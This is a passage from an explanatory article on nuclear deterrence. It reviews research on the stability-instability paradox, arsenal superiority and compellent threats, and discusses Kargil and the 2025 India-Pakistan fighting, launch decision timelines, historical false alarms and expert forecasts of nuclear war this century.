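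Comparing all pairs of countries also brings in many that are irrelevant to deterrence. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, point out that Tanzania and Turkey, for example, were never likely to fight, with or without nuclear weapons. In their data, the results also depend on only a few pairs. On a conflict scale from 0 to 6, nuclear pairs average 0.25 and pairs without nuclear weapons average 0.01. But 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict, and five account for about 85 per cent of the total. India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter of the total, in 2 per cent of the years of observation.

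Reverse causation is also a problem with these figures, since states with dangerous enemies have more reason to build nuclear weapons. A simple comparison would then make the weapons look like a cause of conflict, even if they had prevented some of it.

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to avoid these problems with a method called synthetic control. For each pair of nuclear-armed states, they built an artificial comparison pair from a weighted mixture of other pairs. They chose the weights to match the real pair's level of conflict before both states had nuclear weapons, then compared the real and artificial pairs afterwards. They did this for India and Pakistan from 1990, China and India from 1988, and North Korea and the United States from 2006. Only India and Pakistan fought clearly more than their artificial counterpart. That difference could also be due to the insurgency that began in Indian-administered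 Kashmir in the late 1980s, shortly before Pakistan is thought to have acquired a weapon.

Studies that count only direct clashes may miss much of what the stability-instability paradox predicts. The Cold War superpowers usually fought through allies and clients, as in Angola and Afghanistan. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) also measured indirect conflict and found it significantly more common between states that both have nuclear weapons. That fits the paradox well, although great powers with global interests might back opposite sides in other countries' wars even without nuclear weapons.

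### Does a larger arsenal win crises?

Scholars also disagree about whether having more nuclear weapons than an opponent helps a state get its way. In 2013 the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued that it does, because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one. The brinkmanship formula partly supports this reasoning. If a larger arsenal halves L from 1,000 to 500 times the value of the prize, the risk worth taking doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. In an H-Diplo roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser objected that this reasoning does not answer the older argument against superiority, that when war would leave both countries in ruins, the difference in damage has little effect on what leaders decide.

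Kroenig tested the idea on 52 observations from 20 crises and found that states with larger arsenals won more often. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later chapter using a dataset of the same size, reports that these states were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

The 52 observations are 26 pairs of opponents, each counted once from each side. If one state wins, the other does not, so the second observation adds little information. Kroenig tried to adjust for this, but *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013) found that a coding error had sorted the observations into 17 groups instead of 26. In the original analysis, a result this strong would occur by chance about 0.3 per cent of the time if superiority had no effect. Correcting the groups raised that figure to 4 per cent, and a better adjustment for small samples raised it to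 7 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

Some of the cases are also doubtful. The dataset lists France in the 1961 Berlin crisis with an arsenal of zero. It counts a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although Belgian troops carried it out and the United States mainly supplied aircraft. For the crises between India and Pakistan, nobody outside the two governments could be sure which had more warheads. After making changes they considered reasonable, Higgins and colleagues found that a secure second-strike capability predicted success better than having more weapons. This fits Wohlstetter's argument, but it comes from the same small set of crises, and Higgins and colleagues warned against relying on it.

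In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) collected a different set of cases, 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up, and threatened force if it refused. Such a threat is called compellent, whereas a deterrent threat is meant to stop the other side from acting. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the challenger using force. By that standard, coercion failed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq left Kuwait only after losing a war.

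| | Nuclear-armed challengers | Other challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Compellent threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Success rate after adjusting for stakes, military balance and other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% |
| Demands concerning territory or leadership | 51% | 72% |

*Figures from Sechser and Fuhrmann. After adjustment, the difference in success is not statistically significant.*

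Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the results by arguing that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing things. They cannot rescue hostages, and they may destroy the city or territory that the challenger wants. Using them would also bring a severe international backlash, and a challenger's own survival is seldom at stake. A threat to use them is therefore hard to believe, except in self-defence.

One objection is that nuclear-armed states may get what they want in easy cases without making a threat, so that only the hard cases appear in the data. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs of this. Nuclear-armed challengers were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership, as the table shows, and many of their failures concerned things the target could easily have conceded. For example, North Korea refused to return the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Iran refused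 to release American embassy hostages in 1979. A statistical model that accounted for which threats states make gave much the same answer. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* points out that these checks don't account for which states build nuclear weapons. Ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build them, and may also make more difficult demands.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that neither side in this debate has properly tested whether nuclear threats work, because most of the cases involved no nuclear threat. For example, the United States never suggested it might use nuclear weapons over Kosovo in 1999. Downes and Glaser find only ten compellent nuclear threats since 1945, and judge that 30 per cent succeeded. The plausible successes are the American threats against Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969, and the Cuban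 missile crisis, in which both sides got some of what they wanted.

*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) explains why the size of the arsenals often fails to predict who wins a crisis. Governments usually know roughly how strong an opponent is before a crisis begins. Those that expect to lose stay out or give way early, so those left are well matched in strength and determination. The balance of weapons should matter more when a nuclear threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan. The argument is convincing, but with only ten threats to study, it is close to untestable. Neither Kroenig's results nor Sechser and Fuhrmann's give a government good reason to expect that a few hundred more warheads would win its next crisis.

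### Kargil in 1999 and the fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan are the best test of these theories, because they fought before and after they had nuclear weapons. In 1965, when neither had any, Pakistan sent infiltrators into Indian-controlled Kashmir and India responded by invading Pakistan itself. In 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India fought to drive them out with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but ordered its forces not to cross the line. More than a thousand people died before Pakistan withdrew under American pressure.

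Kargil disproves the claim that nuclear-armed states never fight wars with each other. It also looks like a good example of the paradox, with a weaker state starting a limited war and a stronger one holding back. But scholars disagree about why India held back. Sumit Ganguly credits Pakistan's nuclear weapons, arguing that a government facing an election and an angry public would not have shown restraint just to please foreigners. Paul Kapur cites India's army chief at the time, V. P. Malik, who said that political leaders wanted international support for India's position. *Restraining Kargil* (Gerchicoff, 2013) favours the nuclear explanation. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the matter. The contrast with 1965 supports the nuclear explanation, though both reasons could have influenced the decision.

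India was less cautious in 2025. In April gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India attacked what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two countries then fought with aircraft, missiles and drones, and struck each other's air bases, until a ceasefire on 10 May. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, calls the conflict the first large-scale aerial combat and exchange of missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states, and notes that it included the deepest strikes in the region for 50 years.

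Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not stop India from attacking targets well inside the country in 2025, as they may have in 1999. But neither side launched a ground invasion, which would have threatened Pakistan's survival much more directly. Precise missiles and drones gave India a limited option of the kind that *Threading the Needle* describes, and the four days of intense fighting also fit Schram's idea that nuclear risk encourages short wars. Powell's model can explain why neither side invaded. Because this single episode fits all these theories, it cannot show which is right. It does show that the level of violence India and Pakistan consider safe has risen since Kargil, and neither can be sure where the other's limit now is.

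### Taboo, usefulness and luck

Deterrence cannot be the only reason no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The United States did not use one again during its monopoly, which lasted until 1949, and it later accepted defeat in Vietnam, a country with no nuclear weapons. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and Britain recaptured the islands with conventional forces.

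Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that a moral prohibition developed after Hiroshima and led American leaders to see nuclear weapons as something a decent country does not use. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite her work as evidence that officials, especially in the United States, are reluctant even to suggest using nuclear weapons. But their own practical explanation covers many of the same cases. Nuclear weapons would have been of little use against guerrillas in a jungle, and a nuclear attack on North Vietnam could have brought China or the Soviet Union into the war. The two explanations are hard to separate because a taboo matters most when using a nuclear weapon would be both useful and safe, which has seldom been the case.

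Survey experiments have tested whether Americans would support a nuclear strike that offered a military advantage. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory in Syria. When both had the same chance of success, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance and the conventional strike 45 per cent, about half did. In a 2017 experiment by Sagan and Valentino, a majority said they would approve of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city if it saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers.

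These answers are strong evidence against the idea that most Americans consider nuclear use unthinkable. They are weaker evidence about presidents and generals, who would know more about the consequences and have to live with the decision. Tannenwald's argument is largely about such people, so a taboo could still restrain governments even if much of the public does not share it. But it would restrain them less reliably if a leader could expect public approval for breaking it.

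Luck may also have played a large part, above all in the Cuban missile crisis. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore compatible with a level of risk that few people would accept from any other technology.

Deterrence is also hard to separate from luck. A threat that leaves something to chance works only if events could really get out of control, so some of deterrence's past successes may have depended on events happening to stay under control. If governments ran a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war in each of thirty crises, the chance of at least one such war would be 26 per cent.

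## How could a nuclear war start despite deterrence?

Deterrence fails if a leader decides that using a nuclear weapon is the least bad option. It can also fail when nobody wants a nuclear war, because of a false alarm, an accident or an officer acting without orders. Governments have planned or considered using nuclear weapons first for each of the six reasons Bunn lists: to strike before an expected attack, to stop an enemy from acquiring dangerous weapons, to avoid defeat, to win an important victory, to force a concession, or to fire weapons that the enemy would otherwise destroy.

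### Limited use to avoid defeat

A state that is losing a conventional war might explode one or a few nuclear weapons and hope that the shock makes the enemy stop. The enemy could then back down, fight on with conventional weapons or reply with nuclear ones. If it used nuclear weapons, the first state would have to decide whether to go further. As in brinkmanship, the risk worth running depends on the stakes. A leader who thinks defeat would be a tenth as bad as all-out nuclear war might accept up to a 10 per cent chance of such a war to avoid defeat.

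Russia's war in Ukraine raised the possibility of nuclear use in 2022. Three days after the invasion, Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. In September, with his army retreating in the north-east, he said Russia would use every means it had to defend its territory and that this was not a bluff. He then declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia. According to Bunn, US agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counter-offensive threatened Crimea.

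That estimate applied only if Ukraine threatened Crimea. If the chance of that was one in five, for example, the risk from this route was 10 per cent. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson that November but never reached Crimea, so events did not test the estimate. Dumbacher recounts in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the United States said it would respond to nuclear use with conventional forces.

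In 2024 Russia changed its published doctrine to allow nuclear use against a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Previously, the doctrine allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if it threatened the existence of the state. Ukrainian troops had already invaded Russia's Kursk region that August, and Russia fought them with conventional forces. Its real threshold for nuclear use was evidently higher than some of its threats implied, but nobody outside the Kremlin knows how much higher.

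### Striking first out of fear

Pre-emption means attacking because the enemy seems about to attack. Let D be the damage a state would suffer if the enemy struck first, and d the smaller damage it would suffer after destroying some of the enemy's weapons. If the chance of an enemy attack is q, the expected damage from waiting is qD, and the damage from striking first is d. Striking first therefore looks better when q is greater than d/D. That threshold is 50 per cent if striking first would halve the damage, and 10 per cent if it would cut the damage to a tenth.

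Better counterforce weapons lower d, which makes pre-emption more tempting. They also give the other side more reason to fear an attack and to strike first itself. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first.

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders worried about an American first strike. In November 1983, NATO practised a nuclear attack in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put fighter-bombers in East Germany on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs loaded, according to Jones and Hoffman's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. The CIA concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. A later US review found instead that Washington might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", as quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on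 Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The documents establish that the aircraft were on alert, but are weaker evidence of what Soviet leaders believed.

A state with vulnerable weapons faces a further pressure to launch early, often called "use them or lose them". Missiles in silos cannot move, and an enemy knows where they are. Once an attack is on its way, the state can keep them from being destroyed only by launching them. Having submarines at sea relieves most of this pressure, so the pressure should be strongest for a small nuclear power without submarines.

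### Conventional attacks on nuclear systems

A state could create the same pressures by accident in a conventional war. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear attacks and also help intercept conventional missiles. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack these satellites to help its conventional missiles get past missile defenses, and the United States would then lose some of its ability to detect a nuclear attack.

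*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear use. The victim might use its nuclear forces early because it fears they will not survive. It might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Or it might expect to lose its ability to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and act before this "damage-limitation window" closes.

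Missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, such as China's DF-26, create a similar problem. American forces hunting for conventional DF-26s could destroy nuclear ones by mistake, as Acton explains in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*.

Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radars in May 2024 and destroyed several nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that governments can tolerate attacks on such systems. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. An American attack on the same radars would be much more alarming.

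### Launch under attack, minute by minute

Launch under attack means firing missiles on warning, before incoming weapons arrive. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes how the United States would do this if Russia fired missiles from its own territory. Blair, a former missile launch officer, became a leading critic of the practice.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
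|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
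| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity, and the Pentagon sends the order out |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin firing |
| 50–60 | American missile warheads hit Russia |

*Timeline from Blair.*

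The president has about seven minutes to decide, and the radars may confirm the attack only near the end of that time. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the later steps took as long as in Blair's timeline, the president would have to give the order about five minutes after the launch, before the radars in the table had detected the missile.

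A military officer stays near the president with a briefcase containing communications equipment and a list of prepared attacks. The president also has a card with a code that proves his or her identity. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that the launch order is only about 150 characters long. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two crews can launch them all, so the attack could go ahead even if the other three refused.

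American policy allows the president to wait until the warheads land and then retaliate with the weapons that survive. The 400 land-based missiles carry less than a quarter of the country's deployed warheads, and many of the rest are on submarines at sea. The possibility that an attack on Washington could kill the president or cut communications with the forces is a stronger argument for launching quickly than the risk of losing those missiles.

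*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) recommended keeping the option of a prompt launch because it complicates an enemy's plans. They accepted that haste makes mistakes more likely, and wanted better-prepared advisers and more survivable forces and communications. Blair (2007) thought the pressure was more serious, because both the American and the Russian systems were "geared to launch on warning" and much of the process was almost automatic. A president is free to wait, but most of the briefing would be about how to attack.

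### Who can order a launch?

Every nuclear-armed state wants its weapons to fire whenever its leaders order it and never otherwise. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) explains that these aims conflict, because locks and extra approvals that prevent an unauthorised launch can also delay an authorised one.

In the United States the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can veto the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but a crew in an underground bunker would not know why the president had given it. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any launch order with him or with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. General Mark Milley gave similar instructions near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle points out that neither Schlesinger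 nor Milley had the legal power to stop a launch. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that commanders would question an order that came without a crisis. That is plausible, but this safeguard depends on a few people being willing to delay a president.

The French president and the British prime minister also decide alone. British prime ministers leave handwritten instructions on each nuclear-armed submarine in case an attack destroys the government. Russia's president decides, but the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have nuclear briefcases like his, and outsiders do not know whether a launch needs their agreement. China's procedures are secret, but the decision probably belongs to the top Communist Party leaders, acting through a military commission that Xi Jinping chairs. In India and Pakistan, councils led by the prime ministers decide, and the army has great influence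 over Pakistan's council. Little is known about how Israel would decide.

Some governments have made plans to launch nuclear weapons even if their leaders are killed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes as semi-automatic. If nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership had been lost, a few officers in a bunker could have launched rockets that transmitted firing orders to the missiles. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. These arrangements discourage attacks on the leadership, but they make a false report of such an attack more dangerous.

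### Why a crisis makes false alarms more dangerous

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.01 per cent of hours without an attack. If the chance of an attack in a given hour is p, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real as 0.99p/(0.99p + 0.0001(1 − p)).

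| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after the alarm | Chance if a second detector sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% |

*The last column assumes an equally good detector whose errors are independent of the first one's.*

An alarm that is almost certainly false on a quiet day would almost certainly be real in an extreme crisis, because an attack was already more likely before the alarm sounded. If a second detector detects nothing, that shows that the alarm is false on the quiet day, but in the crisis the odds of a real attack are still even. Leaders can only guess how likely an attack was before the alarm, so a government that exaggerates its enemy's hostility will trust the alarm too much.

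A false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent an hour means about one false alarm a year, not far from what the United States experienced. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted 147 conferences in 18 months at which duty officers discussed possible threats to North America. Only four alerts in 1979 and 1980 led to the next stage, which brought in more senior commanders. The final stage, which includes the president, had never taken place.

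### False warnings from 1979 to 1995

In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, got a call at four in the morning that made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

A more serious alarm followed on 9 November, when a test scenario appeared on the live display at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and reported 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without Carter aboard. Robert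 Gates, a later defence secretary, tells the story in his memoirs.

Accounts differ on how quickly officers dismissed the 1979 NORAD false alarm and whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, stated that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute and rejected the warning within six minutes, and that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft. A 2020 National Security Archive posting reports in its heading that NORAD concluded, eight minutes into the alarm, that an attack was under way. Brown had good reason to reassure the president, so his account should not settle the matter.

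A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused two false warnings of a missile attack in June 1980. NORAD continuously sent test messages to other command posts in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The fault replaced some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers suspected an error from the start because satellites and radars showed no attack. NORAD installed a correction, but the fault returned on 6 June and crews started their engines again. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the situation was "very serious", but that human safeguards would prevent an attack based on false information.

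On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because it had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust. Relations were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. This stopped the warning at the first stage. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and persuade the leadership to act, so popular accounts that credit him with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war probably overstate his role.

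In January 1995 a Norwegian rocket launched to study the northern lights looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the operators. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Specialists disagree about how seriously Russian commanders took the warning. Relations with the United States were fairly good, which made a surprise attack hard to believe.

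### Accidents, unauthorised use and the Cuban missile crisis

An accident could start a war if a government mistook it for an attack. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which protested but did not retaliate. The same mistake during the fighting of May 2025 could have looked like part of an Indian offensive. Bunn notes that accidents are more likely and more dangerous during a crisis, when forces are on the move.

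Electronic locks and rules requiring two people to act together make unauthorised use of nuclear weapons difficult. American, Russian, French and Pakistani weapons are known to have such locks. The locks were much less common in 1962, when the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the missile sites and invading the island, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade. According to *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016), he put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even". On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

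The Cuban missile crisis was especially dangerous on the day before it was settled, because neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled events. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Another strayed over Siberia, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it. Near Cuba, the US Navy dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A signals officer on board later said the captain had ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo before Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him. Other veterans dispute this account. It is better established that Soviet troops in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which Kennedy's advisers did not know about when they discussed an invasion.

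### How close were the near misses?

Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that complex organisations will inevitably have such failures, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and safeguards add new parts that can fail. Officials then blame a component, such as a chip or a tape, instead of the design. The 1980 alarms fit this argument well, because a message meant to check that the warning system worked produced the false warning, and the first correction did not stop it from happening again.

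*"On the brink"—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and rated the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Tertrais found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful. Hart and Goldwater likewise concluded that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to war. The research institute Chatham House gives more credit to luck and to individuals who often disobeyed procedures.

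Tertrais is probably right about most of the technical incidents. In the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the satellites and radars showed no attack, and a launch would still have required a conference with the president, a decision and an order. But 49 cases without a nuclear war cannot show that the risk in each was tiny. If each had carried a 6 per cent risk of nuclear war, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 49.

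Most of the false alarms also happened when a surprise attack seemed unlikely, so they are a poor guide to how leaders would react in a severe crisis. Kennedy's lower estimate of the risk comes to about 0.13 per cent an hour if spread evenly over the thirteen days of the Cuban crisis. If all of that risk had been of a surprise missile attack, an alarm from the detector in the example would have been about 93 per cent likely to be real. NORAD received warnings of an attack during the crisis, but they were false.

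## How likely is a nuclear war this century?

Recent surveys of experts and skilled forecasters imply a chance of roughly 3 to 17 per cent that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people in a war before 2100. These figures are informed opinions, because states have used nuclear weapons in only one war. Nobody can measure how often such wars happen or check which forecasters are good at predicting them.

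### The 2024 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network ran the largest survey of this kind. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the forecasts of 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions of world events. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. A war in which India and Pakistan exploded a hundred small weapons over cities would probably kill enough people to count.

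The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. A separate group of 401 members of the public gave a median of 10 per cent. Opinions varied widely within each group, with the middle half of the experts ranging from 1 to 18.5 per cent and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent. People with high estimates pointed to tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates pointed to how long nuclear weapons have gone unused, and some argued that killing 10 million people would take attacks on several major cities. The abstract of a later article version, in Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, gives the same medians.

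It is hard to say whether superforecasters or experts deserve more trust. Superforecasters have the better record, but mostly on questions that are answered within one to six months. Experts know more about the weapons, but people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it. Debate does not seem to settle the matter. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed several threats to humanity for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's views much.

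Williams and colleagues also asked how likely various events were before 2030, and how each would change the risk of a catastrophe by 2045.

| Event before 2030 | Chance (experts) | Chance (superforecasters) | Risk multiplied by (experts) | Risk multiplied by (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and the United States fight, with over 500 deaths in a year | 5% | 1.8% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Russia and another NATO member fight, with over 500 deaths in a year | 10% | 5.5% | 3 | 1.9 |
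| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| India and Pakistan fight, with over 500 deaths in a year | 20% | 6.5% | 1.4 | 1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Someone deliberately attacks with a nuclear weapon | 1% | 0.5% | 4 | 6.7 |
| A state launches because it wrongly thinks it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident | 1% | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |

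*Median answers from Williams and colleagues.*

For the median expert, the risk of a catastrophe would rise from 5 per cent to about 16 per cent after a war between Russia and the United States, 12 per cent after an invasion of Taiwan and 8 per cent after an Iranian bomb. The median respondent thought an accidental explosion would make no difference, though about 15 per cent of respondents thought it would lower the risk by frightening governments into taking more care.

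These answers are not very consistent. If China has a 25 per cent chance of invading Taiwan, and an invasion would multiply the risk by 2.3, the risk without an invasion must be about 2.8 per cent. The extra danger from an invasion would then make up more than 40 per cent of the total risk. But respondents attributed an average of only 13 per cent of the risk to the rivalry between China and the United States. They attributed 26 per cent to Russia and NATO, 20 to the Korean Peninsula, 19 to India and Pakistan, and 14 to Israel and Iran, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, an online summary of the survey.

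The table also implies a lower total than 5 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of a deliberate attack, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if one occurs, adds 0.2 per cent. A mistaken launch adds about the same. That makes 0.4 per cent by 2030, or about 1.4 per cent by 2045 at the same rate. The same calculation for superforecasters gives about 0.13 per cent, compared with their headline figure of 1 per cent. Medians from different people cannot be combined exactly, and some respondents may have expected the danger to grow after 2030. Even so, the headline figures look more like general impressions than sums of separately estimated risks.

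### From a yearly rate to the rest of the century

A probability P over n years corresponds to a constant yearly rate r, where (1 − r)ⁿ = 1 − P. Over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045, the experts' 5 per cent is equivalent to about 0.24 per cent a year, and the superforecasters' 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent a year. If those rates held for the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 17 per cent at the experts' rate and 3.5 per cent at the superforecasters'. Bunn makes a similar point with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, which comes to about 7 per cent by 2100.

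A constant rate is only an assumption, and most of the danger probably comes in a few crises. Kennedy's lowest guess at the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis was one in three, which is higher than the 22 per cent chance that the experts' rate gives for a hundred years. The rate could also rise as arsenals grow and technology changes, or fall if rivals settle their disputes. A forecast for 2045 gives little evidence of which of these will happen by 2080.

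### What 81 years without nuclear use can show

The risk can also be estimated from the historical record alone, using Laplace's rule of succession. The rule initially treats every yearly chance of nuclear use from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then updates that estimate for each year without use. After n such years, the chance of m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 81 years without use, the chance of another 74 is 82/156, or 53 per cent, which leaves a 47 per cent chance of at least one use by 2100.

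Statisticians often prefer a different starting assumption, Jeffreys' prior, which puts more weight on chances close to 0 or 100 per cent. It gives about 28 per cent from the same record. Both figures count any wartime use, including a single weapon exploded over a ship, so they are not comparable with the survey's estimates for 10 million deaths. Neither starting assumption is very believable. Laplace's, for example, treats a yearly chance of 80 or 90 per cent as being as plausible as one below 10 per cent. Neither method uses any information about deterrence, arsenals or politics.

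The record also provides little evidence for choosing between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates. The chance of going 81 years without a catastrophe would have been 82 per cent at the experts' rate and 96 per cent at the superforecasters' rate, so the record favours the lower rate by a factor of less than 1.2. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally plausible would need about 1,500 years without a catastrophe to conclude that the lower one was 20 times as likely.

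The record is also biased, because only survivors can examine it. Suppose there had been an even chance of a war that killed 80 per cent of humanity, about the share who would go without food in the worst famine scenario. Of all the people alive afterwards in the two possible histories, 83 per cent would be in the one without a war, even though both were equally likely. Philosophers disagree about whether to count people across possible histories in this way. The bias is tiny for smaller wars in any case, because a war that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99 per cent of humanity alive.

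### Estimating escalation one step at a time

Researchers can ask how a particular crisis might get worse instead of asking for a single probability of nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports on three workshops about conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Each workshop considered four hypothetical crises in 2029, each starting with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that a crisis would pass each of five thresholds: another 100 deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, regional nuclear use by the adversary, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on an American state. They could also add escalation routes that skipped thresholds.

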